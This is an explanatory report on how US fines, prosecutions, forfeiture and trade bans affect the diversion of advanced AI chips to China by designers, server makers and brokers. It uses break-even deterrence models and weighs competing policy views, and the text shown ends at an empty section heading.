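# How sanctions and export penalties affect the diversion of AI chips by their suppliers

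## Suppliers, diversion and the penalties they face

Diversion means sending controlled goods to a buyer, use or country other than the one the seller declared or the government licensed. Governments have long fought the diversion of missile parts and nuclear equipment. US officials have also had to fight the diversion of computer hardware since October 2022, when the United States began restricting exports of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. Nobody has an exact count of the diverted chips, but the research group Epoch AI estimates that they total hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

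The US government responds to diversion with fines, prosecutions and trade bans against suppliers, meaning anyone who sells or passes on the chips, from the company that designs them to a broker working alone. The effect of these penalties is much less clear. A supplier who fears a fine may start to check its customers, hide its sales better, or leave the business to someone less cautious.

### Why the United States restricts AI chips

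AI chips are dual-use goods, which *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) defines as commodities, software or technologies with both civilian and military applications. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules for such goods, issues licences and investigates violations. The Justice Department prosecutes criminal cases. BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date.

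On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the most powerful AI chips, and computers containing them, on its control list. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) justified the controls on the grounds that China was using such chips to develop advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military planning and logistics, and to commit human rights abuses. The rule also covered certain chips made abroad, so a chip can fall under American law without ever entering the United States. This matters because factories in Taiwan make most of these chips.

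The rule covered chips above certain performance thresholds, so Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, made new ones that fell just below them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that Nvidia cut the speed at which its A100 and H100 chips exchange data with each other from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, then sold the slower versions in China as the A800 and H800. BIS closed that gap on 17 October 2023 by counting a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, which is roughly its performance per unit of area. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the update as an attempt to keep pace with the technology and fix weaknesses exposed in the first year. Nvidia then released the H20, a cut-down H100 with memory well suited to running trained AI models.

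The Trump administration halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August BIS approved the sales on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a chip about six times as powerful as the H20, and BIS wrote this into its rules in January 2026. Under those rules, shipments to China may not exceed half of what US users receive, buyers must identify downstream users, and each chip must pass through a US testing laboratory on the way, which makes it liable to a 25% tariff (Tang and Tran 2026, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*).

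Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to the Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), while about 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong until Beijing approved their entry. On 17 November the company announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping H200s to China. The US government has never allowed Nvidia to sell its more advanced Blackwell chips to China, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes.

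A supplier's legal position therefore depends on the chip model and the date. In March 2025 a distributor could sell an H20 to an ordinary Chinese company without a licence. By May it needed one, and by August there was a way to get one. Any count of diverted chips also depends on which chips were restricted at the time.

### From the designer to the end user

Nvidia and AMD design chips but do not run the factories that make them. Server makers build the finished chips into machines, which typically hold several chips along with networking and cooling equipment. They sell the machines directly to big customers and through distributors to smaller ones. The buyer is often a data-centre company, which may use the computing power itself or rent it out. The end user is the organisation that runs its work on the chips.

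Of all the suppliers, the chip designer has the most to lose from an illegal sale and is usually the furthest from it. Its staff know how many chips they have sold and to which server makers, and they may see orders from a small country for more chips than its data centres could easily use. But they do not necessarily know who ends up operating the machines. Nvidia has developed software that can indicate the country in which a chip is running, but Tang and Tran report that it appears to work only for Blackwell-class chips, and early demonstrations of such techniques could locate a chip only to within a few hundred miles.

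A server maker's sales staff are closer to the customer than the chip designer is. They take the order, know the delivery address and hear from whoever later wants repairs, so they are equally able to notice a false customer or help one. Distributors and brokers have the easiest opportunity to divert chips, since reselling is their ordinary business. Some sales run through a pass-through company, which buys as the declared customer and sends the goods on to the real one. To the chip designer, such a sale can look complete and lawful, with a named buyer in a permitted country.

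Data-centre companies can do the same thing on a larger scale. They can also keep the machines where they promised and rent them over the internet to a Chinese customer, which involves no physical diversion. Tang and Tran call remote access a path of least resistance for restricted buyers. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to bring it under export control law, and in November 2026 the administration moved to limit chip sales to overseas data centres that plan to serve Chinese companies remotely.

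Officials can also detect diversion through end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*, a lawyers' summary of the agency's figures, reports 1,840 checks in 73 countries during fiscal 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment. These checks cover all controlled products, not only chips, and BIS has had trouble inspecting buyers in China. Under an October 2022 policy, if a foreign government stalls a check for 60 days, the buyer risks being placed on a public list of unverified companies. After another 60 days, the buyer can be placed on a more restrictive list.

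BIS publishes "red flags" that oblige exporters to look more closely at a suspicious order. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that a legal standard based on knowledge limits a firm's liability for what others do with its products. It is hard to punish a company for someone else's resale if it did not know about the resale and had no obvious reason to know.

### Fines, prison and trade bans

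The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section on export control and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* page give the maximum punishments for violators.

| Penalty | Maximum | Whom it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Civil fine | For each violation, $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher | Any company or person that violates the rules |
| Criminal prosecution | For each violation, a $1 million fine and, for individuals, 20 years in prison | Those who violate the rules wilfully, conspire to do so or help |
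| Forfeiture | The goods, the property used in the crime and the gross proceeds | Those whom a court has convicted |
| Denial order | Exclusion from all trade subject to US export rules, for up to 10 years after a conviction | Violators, and people or firms with business ties to a convicted party |

The maximum civil fine is either a fixed sum, which BIS adjusts for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Twice the value is greater for transactions above about $187,000, so a seller who illegally ships $10 million of servers faces a fine of up to $20 million. The ratio of the fine to the value of the illegal sales is called the penalty multiple, and in large civil cases it can be at most two. BIS can impose a smaller fine, and does so for companies that cooperate or report their own violations (voluntary self-disclosure).

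David Peters, who heads enforcement at BIS, wants a higher maximum penalty. In his testimony to Congress, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters (2026) compared the current maximum with that for arms exports, which is about $1.2 million for each unlawful transaction. The difference matters less for large sales of AI hardware, because current law already allows penalties of twice the transaction value, which exceeds $1.2 million for any sale above $600,000. A bill in the U.S. Congress, *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, would raise the maximum to $1.2 million or four times the transaction value. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 44 votes to none in April 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

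Criminal punishment requires proof that the person acted wilfully. The general provision on civil fines does not mention wilfulness, so a company can owe money for a mistake, including an honest misreading of the rules. BIS investigations led to 65 convictions of people and companies in fiscal 2025, for all kinds of goods. The law also provides for forfeiture of gross proceeds, not just profit. A broker who buys servers for $9 million and sells them for $10 million stands to lose the whole $10 million, although the profit was only $1 million.

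A denial order bars anyone, including suppliers, freight companies and customers, from taking part in an export transaction under US rules with the denied party. BIS can issue a temporary order to prevent an imminent violation without first hearing from the company. These orders last up to 180 days at a time, and BIS can renew them for up to a year where it sees a pattern of violations. After a conviction, the ban can extend to anyone connected to the convicted person by ownership, control or responsibility, which makes it harder to keep exporting through an affiliated firm. BIS issued 29 denial orders in fiscal 2025.

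BIS has five years to bring a case, and Peters has urged Congress to extend the limit to ten, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026).

### Punishing a seller and restricting a buyer

Journalists and officials use "sanctions" to mean both penalties for suppliers who have broken a rule and restrictions on buyers, whether or not those buyers have broken one.

The main restriction on buyers is the Entity List, on which BIS names foreign parties that it believes act, or may act, against US security or foreign policy. Anyone sending them controlled goods needs a licence, which BIS usually refuses. It added 142 names in fiscal 2025 and granted only 16 new licences for sales to parties on the list in the last three quarters of 2025. The restriction can apply to ordinary goods. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the German engineering firm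 Exyte paid $1.5 million after its Shanghai branch passed flowmeters and similar equipment to SMIC, a large Chinese chipmaker on the list.

The clearest example of the two measures side by side also involves SMIC, which BIS put on the Entity List in 2020. After the listing, the American company Applied Materials continued to supply SMIC with chipmaking machines through a South Korean subsidiary, without the licence that BIS said it needed. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay a fine of $252 million, the statutory maximum, and SMIC paid none of it.

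Restricting a buyer can create demand for diversion, because a buyer that cannot order openly needs someone else to order for it. The Entity List covers only the named parts of a company, and when the Chinese telecommunications firm Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a government consortium in 2020, Honor was no longer subject to the controls. The list can also be used to punish suppliers as well as buyers. In September 2025, BIS added several Chinese firms that it accused of supplying SMIC.

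Nonproliferation sanctions also apply to foreign suppliers of weapons-related technology. The State Department's *Imposition of Nonproliferation Measures Against Foreign Persons* (2026) covers six parties, including companies in China, Lebanon, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. For two years, they cannot receive US government contracts, US assistance, US arms or new export licences. The underlying law covers weapons-related transfers to or from Iran, North Korea and Syria, so it does not apply to the diversion of AI chips to China. Other measures add a ban on imports into the United States. The Treasury can also freeze assets, and a Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) advisory on North Korean missile purchases refers exporters to the Treasury's list of blocked persons. These sanctions are relevant here because the United States has used them against foreign suppliers for far longer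 than it has controlled AI chips.

### Four kinds of supplier

Large publicly traded companies are the easiest suppliers to penalise. They have money to pay fines, lawyers who respond to BIS, and businesses that depend on export licences. A company can plead guilty to a crime but cannot be imprisoned. The design-software firm Cadence, for example, pleaded guilty in July 2025 over sales to a Chinese military university.

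A sales manager who knowingly arranges a diversion is personally liable and faces up to 20 years in prison for each offence. The manager's interests may differ sharply from the company's, since an employee can collect a commission on a sale for which the company is later fined. The company's compliance department may also know nothing of what a salesperson has agreed with a customer.

A small broker may own little beyond the current shipment. Such a broker can't pay a fine of twice the transaction value, so the penalties that matter are arrest, seizure of the goods and exclusion from further trade. US authorities can arrest a broker who lives in Texas much more easily than one who never leaves a country that will not extradite.

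A state-linked supplier is one that a government owns, directs or protects. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Sanctions on Three Chinese Entities for Missile Tech Proliferation* gives three examples: an academy of each of China's two big aerospace corporations, and the arms trader Poly Technologies. The State Department barred their products from the United States and denied them American export licences and government contracts. The effect of these measures depends on how much each supplier sold to the United States or bought from it beforehand.

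## How a penalty enters a supplier's calculation

Economists treat punishment as a loss that an offender risks. The standard account is Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), in which a person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and money in another way. The choice depends on the chance of conviction, the size of the punishment, the income available from lawful work and the person's willingness to break the law at all. Becker did not assume that offenders know the true odds or calculate quickly. The same reasoning can be used to work out how likely punishment must be before an illegal sale stops being profitable for a supplier of AI chips.

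### The break-even probability

Suppose a supplier can sell servers worth V to a forbidden buyer and earn a profit equal to a share m of that value. The authorities punish the sale with probability p, and the fine is k times V, where k is the penalty multiple. If the supplier keeps its profit even when it has to pay the fine, it gains mV and expects to lose p × k × V. V appears on both sides and cancels out, so diversion pays when

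m > p × k

The break-even probability is m divided by k. A supplier that cares only about money will sell only if it thinks the chance of punishment is lower than that.

The table below gives illustrative break-even probabilities for a server maker and two brokers. The server maker's 10% margin is an assumption. For the brokers, V is the price they paid, to which they add 50% or 100%. These markups fit the reporting up to 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*, relaying a Financial Times investigation, put the premium in July 2025 at about 50%, or more than $100,000 on a rack of eight B200 chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts resale prices at up to 1.5 to 2 times the server maker's price. One American broker allegedly called the business "lucrative" in a March 2024 message, according to Fortune (2026).

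| Supplier | Fine of twice the value (k = 2) | Fine of half the value (k = 0.5) | Fine of twice the value, plus forfeiture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server maker, 10% margin | 5% | 20% | 3% |
| Broker, 50% markup | 25% | 100% | 14% |
| Broker, 100% markup | 50% | Diversion always pays | 25% |

With the maximum fine of twice the sale's value, which Applied Materials paid, a 5% chance of punishment is enough to cancel the server maker's expected profit. If the company expects to settle for half the sale's value, the chance must be 20% to do the same. A broker who doubles their money could pay the smaller fine every time and still make a profit.

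The result for brokers also depends on which price BIS uses. If BIS doubles the resale price instead of the purchase price, the break-even probabilities in the first column fall from 25% and 50% to about 17% and 25%.

Forfeiture makes a large difference because it takes the gross proceeds. A server maker that loses the whole payment as well as the fine loses V once more, so diversion pays only when

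m > p × (k + 1)

A broker who buys servers for $1 million and sells them for $1.5 million risks losing $3.5 million (the proceeds plus a $2 million fine) to make a $500,000 profit, which gives the 14% break-even probability in the table. Even without a fine, forfeiture would bring the server maker's break-even probability to 10%, making it a stricter penalty than a civil fine of half the value. But forfeiture requires a criminal conviction, so a supplier is less likely to face it than a civil fine.

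In these formulas, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of punishment. Becker showed that this is true only for people who are indifferent to risk. Someone who dislikes risk will give up the trade before reaching the break-even point.

### Why detection is only a ceiling

Nobody has measured p for chip suppliers. The nearest published figure is the detection rate that Epoch AI assumed when it estimated the total volume of smuggling. Epoch AI based that rate partly on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud, and gave it a median of about 25% and a 90% range of 10% to 80%. At first sight, 25% is far more than enough to deter the server maker and roughly enough to deter a broker with a 50% markup.

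The average chance of punishment is the detection rate multiplied by the share of detected diversions that end in a penalty, so it can't be higher than the detection rate and is probably a good deal lower. The detection rate includes diversions uncovered by journalists, who can't impose fines. The supplier may live in a country that will not extradite. Investigators may find the chips but be unable to show which of several companies knew where the chips were going, or may find them after the five-year limit on bringing a case has passed.

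If 25% of diversions are detected and the fine is twice the value, the server maker breaks even when one in five detected diversions is fined, which is a 5% chance of a fine per diversion. If the fine is only half the value, four in five detected diversions would have to be fined. Even with fines of twice the value, a broker with a 50% markup breaks even only if every detected diversion is fined, and fining every one would not be enough to cancel the expected profit of a broker with a 100% markup.

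Epoch AI's figure is also a share of computing power, so very large cases dominate it. Two alleged schemes, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases. A broker who sells a few servers a month may face quite different odds.

Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat offender exposes their earlier transactions, so repeat sellers run a higher risk on each sale than people who sell only once. If each of ten shipments has an independent 10% chance of discovery, the authorities have a 65% chance of discovering at least one. If that one leads them to the other nine, the risk on every shipment rises from 10% to 65%.

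### Lawful business and empty companies

A large company may have less to lose from a fine than from a denial order, which would also end a server maker's supply of American chips. Suppose a company diverts $100 million of servers for a $10 million profit. If the only penalty is a $200 million fine, the company breaks even at a 5% probability of being penalized. If a denial order would also cost it $1 billion in lawful profits, the total loss rises to $1.2 billion and the break-even probability falls below 1%. The threat of a denial order adds this deterrence only if the company believes that BIS would issue one. It adds almost no deterrence for a broker with no lawful trade.

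Damage to a company's reputation enters the calculation in the same way as a penalty. Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, expected such non-monetary harms to shrink if smuggling became common, since there is less shame in doing what many competitors do.

Unlike the large server maker, a shell company has almost nothing that anyone can take. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000, who treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. The effective penalty is the smaller of the fine and the company's assets. Suppose a shell company earns $5 million on a shipment, passes the money to its owner and keeps $200,000 in the bank. The law allows a fine of $20 million or more, but the company can lose only $200,000, so the sale would be profitable even if punishment were certain. Raising the maximum fine to $40 million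 would not change the calculation, because only penalties that reach the owner or the goods can do that.

Shavell's model is about how much care people take to avoid accidents, so the closest parallel is a distributor deciding how thoroughly to check its customers. In the model, people with few assets take too little care if they are liable for every accident they cause. The problem is less severe if taking proper care frees them from liability, because care then removes the risk of having to pay instead of only reducing it. By the same logic, a small distributor has more reason to investigate a suspicious order if a proper investigation would protect it from a fine.

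Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, argue for distinguishing offenders who can't pay from offenders who aren't caught, since earlier writers had often conflated the two. The distinction is useful here because a larger fine can make up for a low chance of capture only if the supplier has the money to pay it.

Shell companies have drawbacks for smugglers too. Grunewald and Aird compared two ways a large smuggling effort might work in 2025. Many shell companies could place small orders with distributors, or a few real cloud companies could order in bulk from Nvidia or the server makers and send most of the chips on to China. They estimated that smuggling costs would reduce the computing power obtained per dollar by 20% with shell companies and by 3% with cloud companies, though both estimates had very wide ranges. Using cloud companies is cheaper, but it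 requires a working business, which a cooperative local government could seize.

### Delay

A supplier profits from a diverted sale immediately but faces any penalty much later. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), from the Washington research centre CNAS, found that uncovering smuggling could take years, partly because BIS had too few staff and struggled to use the trade data it had. Detection still seems slow. In August 2025, federal prosecutors charged two people in California over alleged exports that began in October 2022. *5G CATS* (2026), a technical proposal for preventing chip trafficking, notes that investigators in this and another recent case reconstructed the shipments from paper records months or years later.

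A fine paid in three years costs a supplier less, in present value, than the same fine paid today. If the supplier discounts future money at 15% a year, a three-year wait cuts the effective penalty by about a third. The break-even probability rises from 5% to 7.6% for the server maker, and from 25% to 38% for the broker with a 50% markup. Delay also gives people time to close a company, move its money or leave the country, which reduces both the chance of punishment and its severity.

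### Prison and commission

Becker expressed a prison sentence in money by adding the prisoner's lost earnings to the value they place on their lost freedom and consumption. The same sentence is therefore a larger penalty for someone who could earn more outside prison. Prison can also penalize the owner of a shell company that has no assets to pay a fine.

A sales manager might earn a 1% commission, or $100,000, on a $10 million diversion, while the company would pay any fine. If the manager risks only the loss of a job worth $500,000, the commission is worth taking as long as the chance of dismissal is below 20%. The company, with its 10% margin, would want to refuse the same sale if the risk were above 5%. The manager and the company therefore disagree about any sale where the risk is between 5% and 20%.

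The threat of prison can close that gap. If the manager would pay $5 million to avoid a prison term, their break-even probability drops to about 2%. That probability refers to a personal conviction, however, and a company can settle with BIS without anyone going to prison. An employer can also change the manager's calculation, for instance by withholding commission until it confirms where the servers went.

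### When a state covers the loss

A government that wants the chips can repay a supplier for its fines or give it new contracts to replace the business it has lost. If the government covers a share g of the penalty, diversion pays when

m > p × k × (1 – g)

If 90% of the loss is covered, the server maker's break-even probability at k = 2 rises from 5% to 50%, and if all of it is covered, the fine has no effect. A state-owned supplier may also accept a sale at no profit because its owner values the chips for military or industrial reasons, and then even a heavy uncompensated fine may not deter it.

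In 2023 CNAS judged that independent entrepreneurs were driving chip smuggling into China more than state-backed networks were. It expected larger and more organised efforts as AI became a higher priority for the Chinese state and the gap between legal and forbidden chips widened. The trade has since grown enormously, but that growth alone does not show who bears the losses when a shipment fails.

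### How heavier penalties can backfire

Suppliers can spend money to reduce their chance of being punished, and a heavier penalty makes that spending more worthwhile. Suppose a broker expects a $5 million profit from diverting servers and faces a 10% chance of punishment, which $1.5 million of concealment would cut to 5%. Under a $20 million fine, concealment would save only $1 million on average, so the broker does without it and expects to clear $3 million. If Congress doubled the fine to $40 million, concealment would save $2 million on average, and the broker would pay for it.

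The heavier fine cuts the broker's expected gain from $3 million to $1.5 million, but the sale still goes ahead, and the authorities are now half as likely to discover it. In this model, if prices stay the same, a heavier fine never makes diversion more attractive to a given supplier, but it can make diversion harder to detect. A fall in the number of cases after a penalty increase could therefore mean either less smuggling or better hiding.

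If penalties drive some suppliers out, chips become scarcer in China and the remaining suppliers can charge more. According to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a server with eight B300 chips cost about 4 million yuan in late 2025 and about 7 million yuan by spring 2026. Four people in the industry linked the increase to a crackdown on smuggling and to the prosecution in March of a Supermicro co-founder. Thubron, in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, relays a later price of more than 8 million yuan. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports that traders in Shenzhen were asking $3 million to $3.4 million by late November.

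The next table puts those prices into the formula, with a fine of twice the US price and no forfeiture.

| Date | Price in China | Price in the United States | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About $570,000 | About $500,000 | 7% |
| Spring 2026 | About $1 million | About $550,000 | 41% |
| November 2026 | About $3 million | About $550,000 | Diversion always pays |

These figures overstate the temptation for any one supplier because they give the whole price difference to a single broker with no other costs, when several intermediaries usually share it. Forfeiture would also restore some deterrence, since a broker who lost the $3 million in proceeds as well as the fine would break even at about 60%. The November prices are doubtful too. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* cites a trader who claimed that people in the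 business were earning around $15 million a month, but also warns that many of the advertisers may be middlemen or scammers.

Penalties were one of several causes of the increase. Chinese companies wanted more computing power, and uncertainty over H200 exports pushed buyers towards the B300. In November, Nvidia reportedly asked its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four South-East Asian countries, and a new US rule restricted the renting of chips in overseas data centres.

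Successful enforcement would also produce high prices, which mean that buyers get fewer chips for their money. The Insider's *WP*, a summary of reporting by the Washington Post, quotes a Shenzhen trader as saying that restrictions raise the price, but that beyond a certain level demand becomes very low, which is bad for business. So a penalty can reduce the number of diverted chips while making each remaining sale more tempting. Which effect is stronger depends on how much buyers cut back as the price rises and how many new suppliers the profits attract.

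Heavier penalties can also discourage companies from disclosing their own violations. Suppose a company finds that it has illegally exported $10 million of servers and thinks there is a 10% chance that BIS will find out without being told. If the maximum fine is $20 million and the company expects to receive it, staying silent costs $2 million on average. If voluntary self-disclosure halves the fine, disclosing costs $10 million for certain. Doubling the maximum fine while keeping the same discount widens the gap from $8 million to $16 million. Companies have other reasons to disclose, such as the fear that an employee will report them first, but those reasons would then have to outweigh the larger gap.

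If only the fine is considered, disclosure saves a supplier money only when the discount for disclosing is greater than the chance of escaping a penalty, which is 90% in this example. The U.S. Code does not set the size of that discount. If BIS only warns companies that disclose, a higher maximum fine makes disclosure more attractive.

### The missing numbers

BIS discloses the size of a fine when it announces a settlement, but most of the other quantities in the formula are not public. Traders do not publish their profits after paying for freight, intermediaries and concealment. Nobody knows how much of a shell company's profit investigators could recover from its owner, how much of a loss a government would cover, or how much a given amount of spending on concealment reduces the chance of discovery. Suppliers also act on the risk they think they face, which may be far from the actual risk,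 particularly after a widely reported arrest.

The chance of detection is uncertain enough to change which suppliers a fine would deter. Epoch AI's range for it is 10% to 80%, so if half of all detected diversions ended in a fine of twice the value, the chance of punishment would be between 5% and 40%. At 5%, the server maker with a 10% margin would break even and both brokers would keep selling. At 40%, only the broker with a 100% markup would keep selling.

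## Four views of what penalties achieve

People who accept the same arithmetic still disagree about what a penalty does, because so many quantities are unknown. Officials at the Commerce Department want larger fines. Several researchers think the bigger problem is that suppliers rarely get caught. Critics of the chip controls expect the trade to continue by other routes whatever happens to any one supplier. Scholars who studied China's arms exports in the 2000s put more hope in pressuring governments than in pressuring companies.

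### Fines that hurt

Kessler (2026), the under secretary who runs BIS, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that too many companies used to treat export controls as "a cost of doing business". A company with billions of dollars in revenue can pay a fine of a few million without changing anything. Compliance staff cost money every year, slow sales and bring in no revenue, so managers have little reason to hire more until the possible fine is large enough to worry the board. Peters, who heads enforcement at BIS, wants fines to punish violators and also push companies to invest in compliance.

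Officials from both parties have held this view. Matthew Axelrod, who ran BIS enforcement under President Biden, said that penalties had to be high enough to "both punish and deter", as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Higher Penalties, Other Measures to Incentivize Export Compliance Under Consideration* reports. In March 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised much larger fines, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Expect 'Dramatic Increase' in Export Penalties, Commerce Secretary Says*.

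Representative Keith Self introduced the House bill to raise the maximum fine from twice to four times the value of the transaction. He wants violators to pay "a price that actually hurts" (Office of Congressman Keith Self, *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control*, 2025). A Republican and a Democrat have proposed the same increase in the Senate (Office of Senator John Kennedy, *Kennedy, Kim introduce bipartisan bill to strengthen penalties for illegal exports*). For the server maker with a 10% margin, the increase would lower the break-even probability from 5% to 2.5%.

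*It's Time for the Semiconductor Industry to Step Up*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, uses banks as its model for compliance. Large banks often employ thousands of compliance staff because they expect massive fines if they fail to check their customers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, imposed $6.4 billion in penalties in 2022, about twenty times what BIS imposed in 2025. The essay calls the chip industry's neglect of compliance a rational decision in a risky business, and argues that only regulatory threats and bad publicity will change it. It recommends that BIS raise its penalties sharply, that the government name offenders publicly, and that chip companies audit their customers and their customers' customers.

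Banking is imperfect evidence that heavy fines work. The essay itself cites TD Bank, which paid almost $2 billion over ineffective money-laundering controls even though banks had been investing in compliance for decades. Fines can make an industry spend heavily on compliance without making every firm in it comply. A bank also deals with its customer for as long as the account is open, whereas a chip designer may never meet the end user.

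The House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates US competition with the Chinese Communist Party, argued in a 2026 report that exporters neglect due diligence partly because the legal cap on civil fines is so low. It recommended higher penalties. It also recommended that chief executives sign a certificate for high-risk export licences, stating that the application is accurate and that the company has done reasonable checks. An executive who knowingly or recklessly signed a false certificate would be personally liable under civil and criminal law. Because shareholders bear the cost of a company's fine, executives may worry more about personal liability than about a larger fine.

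Kessler told Congress that BIS penalties had risen more than 18-fold, from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The comparison exaggerates the change in policy, because one case can dominate a year. Export Compliance Daily notes that BIS fined the hard-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023, under the previous administration, almost as much as all its 2025 penalties combined. Higher totals also don't show that companies have become more careful, since they could come from more violations or from stricter enforcement.

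### The odds of being caught

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a CNAS paper by Grunewald and Fist (2025), argues that the main weakness is how rarely penalties are imposed, rather than their size. Grunewald and Fist calculate that several of the smuggling deals reported in 2024 could each have led to a penalty of more than $200 million under existing law. Few smugglers could pay that much, but few had reason to expect a penalty, because they find that Chinese buyers' long history of illegally acquiring American technology has rarely led to civil or criminal penalties.

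They blame a mismatch in resources. BIS had $55 million for export enforcement in 2024, and they estimate that smugglers could spend more than fifteen times as much as the agency could spend on enforcing the chip controls. A single export control officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australasia, with duties that included inspections, investigations and outreach to companies. A smuggler can register a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, far faster than investigators can unravel it.

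Some of these figures are out of date. Kessler put the enforcement budget at $122 million for fiscal 2026, with 299 positions, 25 of them overseas. The agency is still small for the number of shipments it has to watch, but anyone who uses the 2024 figures to argue that smugglers face almost no risk today should allow for the increase.

The law also gives honest suppliers a reason not to look too closely. BIS can fine a company that did not know about a violation, but Grunewald and Fist report that it has been reluctant to do so. A company that investigates a doubtful customer may lose the sale, and if it finds a problem and ships anyway, what would have been an innocent violation becomes a knowing one. A company that does only the minimum keeps the sale and stays unaware of any problem. Larger fines for knowing violations would give companies more reason to avoid finding out.

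So the two authors concentrate on information. They want exporters to notify BIS when controlled chips change hands abroad, chip designers to add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China, and intelligence agencies to pass on what they learn about smugglers. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) argues for paying insiders 10% to 30% of any penalty that results from their report, as a Senate bill proposes. Employees of server makers, distributors and data centres often see signs of diversion long before an inspector could.

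Grunewald concedes that a tip is of little use if nobody can act on it. Many of the resellers are small companies in places such as Singapore and Malaysia with no presence in the United States. BIS may need a foreign government's help to penalise them, and they may be unable to pay a fine proportionate to the shipment. Better detection raises the chance of punishment only if officials can also reach the offender or the goods.

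### A trade that moves elsewhere

A penalty can remove a supplier but leaves the buyer and the buyer's money in place. If another supplier can take over at little extra cost, the authorities can win case after case without reducing the number of chips that reach China. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, make a similar argument about the controls themselves. They describe Chinese companies stockpiling chips before new restrictions take effect, buying them from black-market traders or through subsidiaries that are not on the Entity List, and renting computing power abroad. They expect buyers to use the other routes more each time Washington closes one.

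Law-abiding suppliers adapt too. Gupta and colleagues point out that China's market for video-game hardware was worth about $33 billion in 2023, which gives chip designers a strong reason to make products that fall just under the government's limits. Chinese engineers then use better software to get more out of those weaker chips. Gupta and colleagues conclude that Washington should stop relying on broad hardware controls and try to identify the uses of AI that threaten public safety.

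Their main evidence comes from Tencent, the Chinese games and internet company, and it supports a theory of displacement less strongly than the title suggests. Tencent trained its largest open model, Hunyuan-Large, on H20 chips, which it could buy legally at the time. It reported using A100 chips for an image model, but the A100 was on open sale in China until October 2022. A later paper on video generation, apparently by researchers who had worked on a Tencent project, described experiments on eight H100s, the number in a single server. Even if regulators dislike the result, a company that trains its biggest model on permitted chips is behaving much as they intended.

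The Chinese AI company DeepSeek is a more disputed example. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's success to better memory management and synthetic data, and concludes that laboratories in rival countries are adapting to hardware limits instead of being held back by them. Grunewald and Fist reply that DeepSeek built its best-known models with H800s, which were legal until October 2023 and only 10% to 30% less powerful than the chips sold elsewhere. They add that the company's founder said its main problem was the chip bans, not money. Lutnick dismissed the idea that DeepSeek had managed without American chips. Commentators can therefore cite the same models as evidence that controls fail, that the early controls were too loose, or that smuggling works.

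Buyers can also switch to Chinese chips. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from another Washington research centre, argues that US controls led Chinese companies and research organisations to invest in substitutes at an unprecedented pace. This is a serious objection to the controls, but a buyer who turns to a Chinese chip no longer needs a smuggler, so diversion falls even though China may end up with just as much computing power. Displacement here means that the illegal trade continues through other firms, routes or methods.

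The best support for that narrower claim is the number of sellers already in the market, which can probably survive the loss of a few. Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for restricted chips and servers on three Chinese online platforms, although some were probably fakes. Press reports they collected from 2024 gave delivery times of weeks rather than months. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, found restricted Nvidia chips still reaching China by several routes, including purchases by universities and transshipment through South-East Asia.

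Penalties can have an effect even if the trade survives them. If new suppliers could replace punished ones at no cost, penalties would have little effect on what Chinese buyers pay. The rise in B300 server prices by spring 2026 therefore suggests that replacing suppliers has a cost, although growing demand also pushed prices up.

### Pressure on governments

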